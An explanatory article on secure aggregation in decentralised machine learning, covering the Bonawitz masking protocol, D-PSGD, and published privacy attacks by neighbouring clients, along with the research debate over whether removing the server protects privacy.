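# Secure aggregation in decentralised learning without a central server

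## What are secure aggregation and decentralised learning?

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute the sum of their private numbers without revealing any individual number. Its main use is in machine learning, where the numbers are the changes that phones, hospitals or banks propose to a shared model after training it on their own data. The usual starting point is the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), which was designed for mobile phones and one central server. Decentralised learning has no central server. The participants, or clients, each hold private data and a copy of the model, and they send their models directly to one another over a network. Combining the two is difficult because the 2017 protocol relies on its server for more than addition.

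### Training with a server and without one

Bonawitz and colleagues built their protocol for federated learning. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes federated learning as a loop of four steps. Each client trains the current model on its own data and uploads the result; the server averages the uploads into a new global model and sends that model back to all the clients. The raw data never leave the client, which uploads only a model update, meaning the parameters or the gradient it produces from its data in one round. A gradient has one number per model parameter, which gives the direction and strength with which that parameter should change to reduce the model's error. The server can take its training step without any single update, using only the sum of the clients' gradients, each multiplied by the number of examples behind it,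 and the total number of examples.

Liu and colleagues distinguish federations of 2 to 100 organisations, which stay online and seldom fail, from federations of phones and other small devices, which may number in the billions and can drop out at any moment. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for phones, and much of it is there to handle dropouts.

The standard algorithm for decentralised learning, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent (D-PSGD), was designed for speed. In federated learning, everything passes through one machine, whose traffic grows in proportion to the number of clients. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, instead had each client exchange models only with its neighbours in a graph, called the topology. The busiest client's traffic then grows with its number of neighbours, or degree,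 which is two in a ring of any size. On slow networks, D-PSGD ran up to ten times faster than its centralised counterparts. Other proponents of decentralised learning claimed that removing the server also protects privacy, but Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that they had offered no evidence for this.

Write wᵢ for client i's model at the start of a round and dᵢ for its degree. In the form that Pasquini and colleagues give it, D-PSGD then has three steps:

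1. **Local training.** Client i draws a small random batch of its own data, computes the gradient gᵢ and takes a step of size η. The result, xᵢ = wᵢ − η·gᵢ, is its model update.
2. **Exchange.** Client i sends xᵢ to every neighbour and receives every neighbour's update xⱼ.
3. **Averaging.** Client i replaces its model by the average of its own update and those it received:

   new wᵢ = (xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ) / (dᵢ + 1), where j runs over the neighbours of i.

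Lian and colleagues averaged first and then applied the gradient, and noted that their theory still holds if the order is swapped. They also allowed unequal weights, provided that client j has the same weight in client i's average as i has in j's, and that the weights in each client's average add up to one. The plain average above meets both conditions when all clients have the same degree.

The term Σⱼ xⱼ is the neighbourhood sum. Client i needs only this sum from its neighbours, just as a federated server needs only a total. In plain D-PSGD, however, client i receives each neighbour's update separately.

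Repeated averaging lets a client benefit from data held by clients it never communicates with directly, as a simple example without the training step shows. Four clients A, B, C and D form a ring, so A's neighbours are B and D, and their "models" are the single numbers 36, 0, 0 and 0. In each round, every client averages its number with those of its neighbours. After one round, A, B and D hold 12, while C, which has no link to A, still holds 0. After the second, A holds 12 and the other three hold 8. After the third, A, B and D hold 9.33 and C holds 8. The total stays at 36, and all four numbers approach the average, 9. Consensus is the state in which repeated averaging has made all the clients' models equal.

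In real training, each local step makes the clients' models diverge, and averaging brings them closer together. Pasquini and colleagues measure how far apart the models are with a consensus distance, the squared difference between two clients' models averaged over all pairs of clients. It approaches zero as the network approaches consensus. Lian and colleagues proved that the local models converge to one another, so any client's copy can serve as the final model.

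The topology determines how fast this happens and how much communication it takes. In *Decentralized Learning Made Easy with DecentralizePy*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with 256 clients, first in a ring, then in a graph where each client had five neighbours, then with every client linked to all the others. After the same number of rounds, the fully connected network was the most accurate and the ring the least, but the fully connected network took nearly three times as long. A network in which each client got five new random neighbours every round was almost as accurate as the fully connected one in the same time, with 51 times less communication. Results like this are why clients usually have few neighbours. According to *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), clients in mainstream decentralised learning average only with their direct neighbours,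 unlike designs in which every client broadcasts to all the others. Fully connected decentralised learning is in effect federated learning, and the two compute the same thing if every client takes one local step per round.

### Why a model update gives data away

A gradient is computed from training data, and sometimes that data can be recovered from it. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algebra for a neuron in a network's first layer. If the neuron responds to a training example, the gradient of its weights is the example multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias (the constant that the neuron adds) is that same number. Anyone who has both gradients can recover the example by dividing the first by the second. For instance, a patient record with the entries 52 and 3 might produce a weight gradient of 10.4 and 0.6 and a bias gradient of 0.2, and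 dividing by 0.2 gives 52 and 3. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a simpler leak in a keyboard model that predicts the next word. Such a model commonly has a parameter for each word in the vocabulary whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero gradients reveal which words the user typed.

Reconstructing training examples from an update is called gradient inversion. When a batch contains several examples, the division yields only a mixture of them, so attackers need a more elaborate method. The common one starts from a random guess at the data, computes the gradient that guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. Its success depends heavily on the data and the model. For images, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judge it improbable in modern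 configurations when the server follows the protocol, even if the update comes from a single image. They don't consider servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already know a lot about the data's statistical distribution, and they leave the question open for other kinds of data. The risk appears greater for text and tables. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the server does tamper with the model, and it recovers table rows exactly, with a certificate that they are correct. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, reconstruct private text from the gradients of language models, in batches of up to 128 sequences. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recover exact sentences even from an update averaged over many clients.

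Membership inference tries to determine only whether a particular record was in a client's training data. If the client is a heart clinic, that may be enough to reveal a diagnosis. The attack works because training fits the model to the records it has seen, so a record from the training set produces only a small gradient and usually a more confident prediction, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains. Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack for centralised models, and Nasr and colleagues extended it to federated learning. According to *United We Defend* (2026), attacks that track a record over several rounds are stronger than those that use single updates.

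Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation starts from the observation that the server wants only the sum. Number the clients and let every pair of them, i and j with i < j, agree on a random number sᵢⱼ that nobody else knows. Client i adds it to its update and client j subtracts it. A number used this way is a mask, and in full the client's message is

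yᵢ = xᵢ + (sum of sᵢⱼ over all j > i) − (sum of sⱼᵢ over all j < i), modulo R.

"Modulo R" means that the arithmetic wraps round at R like a clock, so every result lies between 0 and R − 1. When the server adds all the messages, each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and leave the sum of the updates.

Suppose three clients have the updates 12, 30 and 25, and R = 100. Their masks are s₁₂ = 45, s₁₃ = 81 and s₂₃ = 64.

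| Client | Update | Masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 45 + 81 | 138, which wraps to 38 |
| 2 | 30 | − 45 + 64 | 49 |
| 3 | 25 | − 81 − 64 | −120, which wraps to 80 |
| Sum | 67 | 0 | 167, which wraps to 67 |

The server receives 38, 49 and 80 and adds them modulo 100 to get 67, the correct total. It learns nothing about client 1's update from the message 38, because for every possible update from 0 to 99, exactly one total mask would have produced 38, and all those masks were equally likely. The arithmetic has to wrap because with ordinary unbounded numbers, a very large message would be evidence of a large update.

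Updates are long vectors of decimal fractions, so the clients first clip the entries and round them to integers. They also choose R larger than any possible sum, which makes each entry a little longer. For 1,024 clients and a model with about a million parameters of 16 bits each, Bonawitz and colleagues report that total traffic is 1.73 times what it would be if the updates were sent unprotected.

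An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious attacker may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending false messages or lying about who is present. Either kind may collude with others by pooling what they know against another client. If client 2 colludes with the server in the example, they can remove 45 from client 1's message, but 81 still hides its value, so they learn only that the values of clients 1 and 3 sum to 37. If client 3 joins them, nothing hides client 1's value. No cryptography could prevent this, since colluders who know the total and every other value can subtract.

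### Agreeing on masks, and losing a client

For a model with millions of parameters, each mask has millions of entries, so sending a mask between every pair of clients would create enormous traffic. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each pair agree on a short random seed. Both clients feed the seed to a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches it into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed, so they obtain the same mask.

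The seed comes from a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can read everything they send. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. Alice picks a secret exponent, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. Bob picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and publishes 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. Alice raises Bob's 5 to her own exponent and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his exponent and gets 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4. That 4 is their pairwise key. An eavesdropper sees 2, 11, 8 and 5, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from these. However, the method doesn't let Alice verify that the 5 she received came from Bob.

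The sum is wrong if a client drops out after the pairs have fixed their masks. If client 3 in the example drops out, the server holds 38 and 49, which add up to 87, but the updates of clients 1 and 2 add up to 42. The difference, 45, is 81 + 64 after wrapping. Clients 1 and 2 could reveal the seeds they shared with client 3, but one of them might drop out while doing so, and the protocol would then have to recover from that dropout too.

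Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing, which Adi Shamir devised in 1979. It splits a secret into n pieces so that any t of them restore it and any smaller number reveal nothing. When t = 2, the scheme uses the fact that two points fix a straight line. To share the secret 7, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out points on the line 7 + 3x, such as 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two holders can work out the line and its value at x = 0, which is the secret, while a single point fits lines with every possible value there. Larger thresholds use curves of higher degree, and the arithmetic again wraps, this time at a prime number. At the start of the round, every client shares its Diffie-Hellman secret key among the others in this way. If a client drops out, any t survivors can rebuild its key and, from that, every mask it had agreed on.

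Rebuilding the masks is risky because client 3 may only have been slow. If its message, 80, arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can add back 145 and read the update, 25. A malicious server could also do this deliberately by declaring client 3 gone. Each client therefore adds another, private mask and shares out pieces of that mask's seed too. The surviving clients then release the pieces of a client's key if it dropped out, or the pieces of its private seed if it stayed. An honest survivor never releases both for the same client.

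The threshold t determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. If the server acts alone, t must be more than half the number of clients. If just under a third of the clients may collude with the server, t must be more than two thirds of the number of clients, and the server then still learns only a sum that covers at least a third of all clients. These limits also hold for a malicious server if the clients can check which public key belongs to whom. This requires a public-key infrastructure, a trusted register of identities and keys, because otherwise the server could invent clients. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) used no such register in the short first version of the work, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, and accepted that the server could intercept the key agreement.

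### What the server does

Over the course of a round the server in the 2017 protocol has four jobs:

- It relays the clients' messages. Phones generally cannot open connections to one another, so the public keys and the encrypted pieces of every secret all travel through the server.
- It keeps the list of participants. At each stage it waits for answers, strikes off the clients that have not replied, and tells the rest who is left. Against a malicious server the clients sign this list and compare signatures, since a server that told different clients different things could collect more pieces than it should.
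- It receives the masked updates and adds them.
- It organises recovery after dropouts: it asks the survivors for the right pieces, rebuilds the secrets, recomputes the left-over masks and takes them out of the sum.

Recovery takes by far the most computation of these. With 1,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, Bonawitz and colleagues measured about 1.7 seconds of computation per client and 5 seconds for the server when nobody dropped out. The server needed 3 minutes when 10 per cent of the clients dropped out and nearly 7 minutes when 30 per cent did, while the clients' computation time hardly changed.

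Clients in this design receive keys, encrypted pieces and lists of names, and no number of colluding clients can learn anything about the others' updates without the server's help. In D-PSGD, each client receives its neighbours' updates directly, as the server did, and Pasquini and colleagues found that it can become as powerful an attacker as the server. D-PSGD also has no party to keep a common list of clients or collect the pieces of a lost key. For a mask to cancel in client i's neighbourhood sum, two of i's neighbours must share it, but those two may have no link over which to agree on it.

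## What can a neighbour learn if nothing is masked?

Removing the server stops any one machine from collecting everybody's updates, which is why decentralised learning is said to protect privacy by itself. But it also gives every client some individual updates, whereas a federated client receives only the averaged model. The averaged model is a poor source for an attacker. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) reports that gradient inversion from it gets much weaker as the number of clients and the batch size grow.

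Pasquini and colleagues ran the first detailed test of whether clients are better off as a result. They trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on three standard sets of labelled photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10), dividing the photographs evenly and at random among the clients. They used three topologies: a torus, which is a grid whose edges wrap round so that every client has four neighbours; random regular graphs, in which all clients have the same number of randomly chosen neighbours; and a social network of 32 members with an average degree of 5.74. All clients started from the same model and kept the same neighbours throughout. For comparison, they also trained the same number of clients with a server, and every client took part in every round.

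### Why sparse and dense networks both leak

In a sparse network, a client's model depends mostly on its own data and its neighbours' data. Pasquini and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five clients. Client 1's only neighbour is client 2, whose update it gives a weight of 1/2. Client 5's update must first pass through clients 4, 3 and 2, which each average three models. Client 1 then averages two, so the update arrives four rounds later with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54. A server would give each of the five updates a weight of 1/5. Pasquini and colleagues use the term local generalisation for this effect, in which each client's model fits nearby data better than distant data until the network reaches consensus, and its updates reveal more about the client that sent them.

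To measure the effect, they ran membership inference on the updates that a randomly chosen client received from its neighbours. The attack scores the model's prediction for a photograph and guesses that the photograph was in the training set if the score passes a threshold. They compared this with the same attack by a federated client on the global model. Because the two systems learn at different speeds, they made the comparison at equal generalisation error, which is the accuracy on training data minus that on unseen data.

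The attack worked better in the decentralised network than in the federated one until consensus, when the two became equally vulnerable. The difference appeared even where the generalisation error was close to zero and the federated attack did little better than guessing. In random regular graphs of 36 clients, raising the number of neighbours per client from 3 to 24 reduced the leakage. Adding clients to a torus increased it, because the average distance between clients grows while each still has four neighbours. Taking two or three local training steps per round also increased it. A test on film reviews instead of photographs gave consistent results.

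Adding links reduces local generalisation but gives each client more updates to work with, which Pasquini and colleagues call system knowledge. Each neighbour's update is a different mixture of the models in the network. An attacker can average the updates from its other neighbours, subtract that average from the victim's update and scale up the remainder to estimate what the victim's own data contributed. Early in training this works badly, because the models still differ too much for the average to approximate what the victim received from others. Later, when the models are close but not yet equal, it works better than attacking the victim's update directly. An attacker can estimate how close the models are from the updates it receives, and choose the better attack.

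With few links, each update reveals a lot about its sender. Adding links reduces this leakage but lets each client see more updates, and in a fully connected network every client receives exactly what a federated server would. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no topology protects a client from a curious fellow client as well as federated learning does.

### Recovering a neighbour's gradient

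Gradient inversion needs the gradient and the model at which the client computed it. A federated server has both. In D-PSGD, the attacker receives the victim's model after the training step, xᵥ, but not the model before it, wᵥ. If it can work out wᵥ, the gradient follows from the update rule:

gᵥ = (wᵥ − xᵥ) / η

The attacker knows the victim's model wᵥ in the first round, because all clients start from the same model, and again at consensus, the state the algorithm is meant to reach, because all models are then equal. The clients could prevent the first case by starting from different models, though that may affect learning.

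In any other round, the attacker can calculate wᵥ if it is also linked to all the victim's other neighbours. The victim's model is the average of the updates that the victim and its neighbours sent in the last round, and the attacker has all of them. Suppose the victim has two neighbours, the attacker and a third client that is also linked to the attacker. In the last round the victim sent 6, the attacker 3 and the third client 9, so the victim's model became the average, 6. If the victim now sends 5.8 and the step size is 0.1, its gradient was (6 − 5.8) / 0.1 = 2.

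The attacker does not need to know who the victim's neighbours are. It can try different subsets of the updates it received in the last round and keep the subset whose average is closest to the victim's new update, because one training step changes a model only slightly. The attacker needs a link to the victim for only two consecutive rounds, so the attack also works when clients change neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues combined it with an inversion method from 2020 to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 16, and the result was equivalent to what a server that follows the protocol would obtain. Valadi and colleagues' doubts about reconstructing images in modern configurations should apply equally to a server and to a neighbour who holds the same gradient. For text, inversion has advanced since 2020. *TIGER* (2026) inverts the gradients of transformers, the type of network behind today's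 language models, without any tampering by the server.

### Taking over a neighbour's model

A malicious client can manipulate the updates it sends as well as read those it receives. In a federation of 36 clients, one client's update makes up 1/36 of the new model, but in a torus of any size it makes up 1/5 of each neighbour's model. A decentralised client can also send each neighbour a different update, while a federated client can send only one, to the server.

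Pasquini and colleagues' state-override attack turns this partial influence into full control. It requires the same position in the network as gradient recovery: the attacker must receive the updates of all the victim's other neighbours. To replace the victim's model with a model w* of its choice, it sends

x_A = (dᵥ + 1) · w* − Σⱼ xⱼ

where dᵥ is the victim's degree and j runs over the victim and all its neighbours except the attacker. When the victim takes its average, the subtracted sum cancels the honest updates, and only w* remains. In the example above, suppose that the victim and the third client send 5.8 and 9.2, and that the attacker wants the victim's model to become 100. It sends 3 × 100 − 15 = 285, and the victim calculates (5.8 + 9.2 + 285) / 3 = 100.

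The strongest forms of gradient inversion rely on tampering with the model, for example by giving a client parameters that make its gradient encode the batch. State-override lets a neighbour do this as effectively as a malicious server can, by planting the prepared parameters in one round and reading the gradient in the next. Pasquini and colleagues used it to reconstruct STL10 photographs from a batch of 64, and an attacker can target several neighbours at once.

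The attacker has to send its update after it has seen everyone else's. If the protocol prevents that, the attacker can use the updates from the previous round instead. In Pasquini and colleagues' test, an attacker doing this controlled at least 98.7 per cent of the victim's model. An update of 285 among values below 10 should be easy to notice. Pasquini and colleagues accept that robust aggregation, which limits how much any one neighbour can change a client's model, would hamper the attack, but argue that it would not stop it entirely.

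The echo attack described by Pasquini and colleagues requires no training data and no training by the attacker. The attacker takes the victim's update, removes as much of the other clients' contribution as it can, and sends the result to all its neighbours, including the victim. The victim averages its own model with a copy of that model and overfits to its own data. The other neighbours also pass the copy on, so it reaches the victim again by longer routes. In a torus of 36 clients training on CIFAR-100, the victim's generalisation error averaged about ten times that of the clients not under attack, though the same paper elsewhere gives a factor of four. Membership inference against the victim stayed effective even after consensus. Victims with few neighbours were affected most, because the attacker's update has more weight in a small average.

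Robust aggregation made the echo attack more effective. Pasquini and colleagues tested self-centred clipping, in which a client shortens any neighbour's update that lies too far from its own model. This reduces the neighbours' influence but increases the influence of the client's own data on its model, as the echo attack also does.

### Clients that are not neighbours

These attacks all target neighbours, but El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that a client is not necessarily safe even if it trusts its own neighbours. The attackers in the paper are honest-but-curious and know the topology and the weights in every client's average.

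If three clients A, B and C are connected in a line, A can work out C's number without a direct link to C. Suppose they hold the numbers 6, 12 and 30 and average them repeatedly, with no training in between. In the first round, B sends A its number, 12. B then averages the three numbers and sends A the result, 16. A knows that 16 is a third of 6 + 12 + C's number, so C's number must be 3 × 16 − 6 − 12 = 30. In larger networks, every message gives the attacker one linear equation in the clients' private values. The coefficients depend only on the topology and the averaging weights, and the attacker solves for as many values as the equations determine.

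The dilution in Pasquini and colleagues' chain therefore protects clients less than it appears to. Averaging shrinks a distant client's contribution by a known factor, so an attacker who collects enough messages can undo the shrinking. In random graphs and in networks of Facebook friends, one attacker could often recover the values of many clients far outside its neighbourhood. The share of clients exposed tended to rise with the attacker's number of neighbours (rank correlation 0.94). Because the coefficients do not depend on the data, a network's operators could calculate before training which clients a given attacker could expose.

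Training makes the problem harder because every client adds a new gradient in each round, so the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of equations. El Mrini and colleagues therefore assume that each client's gradient stays the same between rounds apart from random noise, and look for the gradients that best fit all the messages. They tested this on a line of 31 clients with the attacker at one end. With a one-layer model on CIFAR-10, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions of images held by clients up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it succeeded up to 26 steps away. In a network of 15 clients based on marriages between Florentine families, most clients could reconstruct a large share of the others' images.

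The conditions favoured the attacker. Each client held a single image, and the attack began when the model was already close to convergence. The step sizes were only 0.0001 for the CIFAR-10 line and 0.000001 for MNIST, whereas Pasquini and colleagues started training at 0.1. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that real training usually violates their assumption of constant gradients and that the attack weakens when gradients change quickly. Their experiments show that distance alone does not guarantee protection, but they do not show that an ordinary training run exposes clients 28 steps away. Some variants of decentralised learning average several times after each training step to reach consensus faster, and these are more exposed because the gradients stay constant while the clients average.

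### Membership inference when neighbours change

Much practical decentralised learning does not use the fixed, synchronised networks in these experiments. In gossip learning, clients wake up at different times, and a peer-sampling service keeps giving them new neighbours. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues studied this setting in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024, revised 2025), using 150 clients (60 for CIFAR-100) on three image collections and a table of customer purchases. Their attacker sees every client's model and uses knowledge of the victims' training data to set its threshold. No real client could do this, so the figures are an upper limit for this type of attack.

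With two neighbours per client, changing the neighbours during training made the models both more accurate and less revealing:

| Two neighbours per client | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test accuracy | 15.8 to 76.4% | 30.4 to 80.9% |
| Correct membership guesses (50% is chance) | 72.0 to 98.8% | 67.0 to 94.6% |
| Training records found when 1% of other records are wrongly flagged | 2.0 to 91.8% | 2.0 to 20.3% |

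The ranges cover the four datasets. Changing the neighbours reduces leakage because it mixes the models faster, so each one carries less of its owner's data. Having more neighbours has the same effect but takes more messages. Ten changing neighbours did about as well as 25 fixed ones, which needed 2.5 times as many messages. It also helped if a client waited for several models and averaged them together rather than one by one. Leakage rose considerably when the clients held different kinds of data, and changing neighbours did not make up for that.

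Touat and colleagues also found that models with the same generalisation error can differ greatly in how much they leak. Overfitting early in training left models vulnerable even after the generalisation error had fallen. This casts some doubt on the comparison by Pasquini and colleagues, who treat two systems as being at the same stage when their generalisation errors are equal.

Changing neighbours makes each update less revealing through faster mixing, but it also exposes the update to more clients, so it may not improve privacy overall. Touat and colleagues' measurements leave out this wider exposure because their attacker sees every model. El Mrini and colleagues point out that when neighbours change, an attacker may collect updates directly from more clients over time, and gradient recovery takes only two rounds next to a victim. Touat and colleagues also did not include a federated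 system, so their results do not show whether decentralised learning leaks more or less than learning with a server.

### The case that decentralised learning leaks less

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, compared the two directly and reached the opposite conclusion to Pasquini and colleagues. They measure leakage by mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here it is the information that everything an attacker sees carries about one client's gradient. The attacker is a single honest-but-curious party. In a decentralised network it may be any client, and Ji and colleagues average the leakage over all possible attackers and all their possible victims. They assume that the clients' gradients are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and they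 prove this order:

federated, unmasked ≥ decentralised, unmasked > decentralised, masked ≥ federated, masked

The reasoning for the unmasked cases is short. A server sees every gradient. A client sees only its neighbours' gradients, so its average leakage is the server's multiplied by the density of the network, meaning the share of all possible links that exist. With ten clients and four neighbours each, the density is 4/9. The two are equal only if the network is fully connected. (Strictly, the mutual information between a continuous quantity and itself is infinite, so the comparison makes sense only for gradients of limited precision, as on a computer.)

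Masking the updates with secure aggregation reverses the order, because a sum over all clients hides each client's update better than a sum over a few neighbours. Under Ji and colleagues' assumptions, the sum of nine other clients' gradients reveals about 0.08 bits about each number in any one of those gradients. The sum of four neighbours' gradients reveals about 0.21 bits about each number in a neighbour's gradient and nothing about the other five clients. In their simulations of 10 to 50 clients, a denser network leaked more without masks and less with them. One sentence in their discussion of the experiments gives the opposite result for the masked case, which conflicts with their proof and simulations.

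Ji and colleagues then ran gradient inversion against ten clients training ResNet18, a larger relative of Pasquini and colleagues' network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The decentralised attacker had four neighbours and used an average gradient for the five clients it had no link to. They scored the reconstructions by their similarity to the original images, and the scores matched the order in the proof, with the unmasked server obtaining the best images and the masked federation leaking the least. When the decentralised network was fully connected and unmasked, its clients reconstructed images about as well as the unmasked server.

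Ji and colleagues make two objections to Pasquini and colleagues. First, they argue that the earlier analysis compares decentralised learning with learning through an uncompromised server, and implicitly assumes a topology in which the attacker can see all of its neighbours' honest neighbours. Second, they object that the earlier work relied on one kind of membership inference that later studies found unreliable. When Ji and colleagues ran two such attacks on both systems, they got inconsistent results.

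### What the disagreement depends on

The objection to membership inference is fair, but it affects only part of the earlier argument. Gradient recovery and state-override rely on arithmetic, so they work for an attacker in the right position regardless of how well membership inference performs.

The attacker's position is the more serious issue. In a large torus, two adjacent clients have no neighbour in common, so an attacker that keeps its assigned place can never carry out a state-override, and can recover gradients only in the first round or near consensus. Pasquini and colleagues answer that nothing in D-PSGD makes an attacker keep its place. Clients usually choose their own neighbours, and one that links to everybody satisfies the condition for every victim. Someone could enforce a fixed topology, but that party would need a view of the whole network and could give itself the best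 position, which brings back the central authority that decentralisation was supposed to remove. Clients could also link only to clients they trust, if they can tell whom to trust. So Ji and colleagues' picture fits a network of known institutions with agreed links better than an open network.

The two sides also consider different attackers. Pasquini and colleagues ask what a fellow client can learn, which is little in federated learning. Ji and colleagues assume there is no trusted server, and without masks an untrusted server sees every client's update. Both are right about their own case. Removing the server reduces privacy for a client that trusts it. For a client that doesn't, it improves privacy somewhat, unless another client connects to everyone.

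The leakage of 4/9 in the ten-client network is an average over four clients that are fully exposed to the attacker and five that are not exposed to it at all. The average hides the fact that every client in an unmasked network is fully exposed to somebody, because every client has neighbours. Whether that is better than full exposure to one server depends on whether the client would rather trust one company or several strangers, which mutual information doesn't measure.

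Ji and colleagues' measure also leaves out later messages. It counts only the gradients that neighbours send directly, although clients in their protocol average gradients over several exchanges. El Mrini and colleagues' equations use the later exchanges too. In the line of three clients above, A learns everything a server would have known, although the network is not fully connected. Ji and colleagues' inequality still holds, since no client can learn more than a server that sees everything, but the gap between client and server may be much smaller than the network's density suggests.

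Later work has not repeated the comparison on equal terms. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that shares an author with Ji and colleagues' reply, attributes part of the conflict to the training algorithm. Pasquini and colleagues tested averaging, whereas some of the evidence in favour of decentralised learning comes from methods that treat training as a single optimisation problem across the network, in which neighbours exchange auxiliary variables instead of plain models. Few systems use such methods, according to Li and colleagues, and D-PSGD does not. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) studies a protocol in which colluding clients learn only the sum of the gradients in each group of honest clients that remains connected once the colluders are removed. How much leaks depends on the size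 of these groups, and colluders who know the topology can choose positions that split the network into small ones. A client alone in its group has no protection.

In September 2026, *When Topology Betrays Privacy* still presented the question as a dispute between these two sides. The only earlier attacks on decentralised training in its comparison were those of Pasquini and colleagues and El Mrini and colleagues. Two of its authors also wrote the 2024 reply, and they now report that colluding clients can sometimes recover updates even from masked sums. Neither side defends sending updates unmasked. Pasquini and colleagues expect secure aggregation to stop most attacks that rely on system knowledge, at least if the attacker cannot obtain two sums that differ by a single client. In Ji and colleagues' proof, masking reduces leakage in every connected network of more than two clients.

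## How can clients mask updates so that each neighbour sees only a sum?

In the 2017 protocol each client needs to send only one masked message, because a single server adds up both halves of every mask. In D-PSGD each client adds up a different set of messages, so a mask that cancels for one neighbour may not cancel for another.

### Why one masked message is not enough

For example, clients 1 to 5 form a ring and have the updates 12, 30, 25, 40 and 8, with arithmetic wrapping round at 100 as before. Client 1's neighbours are clients 2 and 5. Client 2 needs the sum of the updates from clients 1 and 3, which is 37, and client 5 needs the sum from clients 1 and 4, which is 52.

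Suppose clients 1 and 3 agree on the mask 45. Client 1 sends 12 + 45 = 57, and client 3 sends 25 − 45, which wraps to 80. Client 2 adds them and gets 137, which wraps to 37, the sum of 12 and 25. But if client 1 sends the same 57 to client 5, the 45 never cancels, because client 3 has no link to client 5. If clients 1 and 4 agreed on another mask, 81, and client 1 put both masks into one message for clients 2 and 5, then 81 would be left over in client 2's sum and 45 in client 5's.

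A mask between direct neighbours doesn't help. If clients 1 and 2 share a mask, client 2 can subtract it from client 1's message, and no third client receives messages from both.

What works is for client 1 to send two versions of its update, one masked with 45 for client 2 and one masked with 81 for client 5:

| Receiver | Sum it needs | Messages it receives | Total after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
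| Client 2 | 12 + 25 = 37 | 57 from client 1, 80 from client 3 | 37 |
| Client 5 | 12 + 40 = 52 | 93 from client 1, 59 from client 4 | 52 |

Rings of three or four clients don't need two masked copies of each update. In a ring of three, every client is linked to both others, so the masks of the server protocol work unchanged. In a ring of four, clients 1 and 3 have the same two neighbours, so a mask they share cancels at both, and each client can send both its neighbours the same message. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Communication Rate of Secure Aggregation over Ring Networks with Pairwise Keys* that with five or more clients, no scheme with independent pairwise keys can work with less than two masked copies of each update. Their scheme needs few keys, since only clients two steps apart share one. A ring of 100 clients needs 100 keys, although there are 4,950 possible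 pairs.

The doubling matters less over ordinary internet connections, where a D-PSGD client already sends its update separately to each neighbour. It can mask each copy differently without sending any more copies. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that each client broadcasts, as a radio does, so both neighbours hear both copies. This is safe because client 2 would see 57 and 93 and learn that the two masks differ by 36, which tells it nothing about the 12.

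### A separate mask for each receiver

The same idea works on any graph. Let i be a sender and k one of its neighbours. Client i agrees on a mask with every other neighbour of k, and sends k

yᵢₖ = xᵢ + (sum of sᵢⱼ over k's neighbours j > i) − (sum of sⱼᵢ over k's neighbours j < i), modulo R.

This is the server protocol's formula, restricted to the neighbours of one receiver. When client k adds the messages it receives, the masks cancel and leave the sum of its neighbours' updates. Each client in effect acts as the server for its own neighbours and as an ordinary participant in each neighbour's aggregation. If the receiver weights its neighbours unequally, each sender can multiply its update by its assigned weight before masking.

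A receiver needs at least two neighbours, because with only one, the sum would be that neighbour's update. Having more than two also helps. In a ring, each receiver sums the updates of two neighbours, so if one of them colludes with the receiver, the other's update is exposed.

Unlike D-PSGD, the scheme requires clients to know who their neighbours' neighbours are and to exchange secrets with them. In *Secure Aggregation Meets Sparsification in Decentralized Learning*, Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) address the second requirement by separating the graph of which clients average with each other from the graph of which clients can exchange messages. They argue that in real systems almost any two clients can connect, so two clients without a link in the averaging graph can still agree on a mask. That assumption is plausible for hospitals or company servers, but less so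 for phones.

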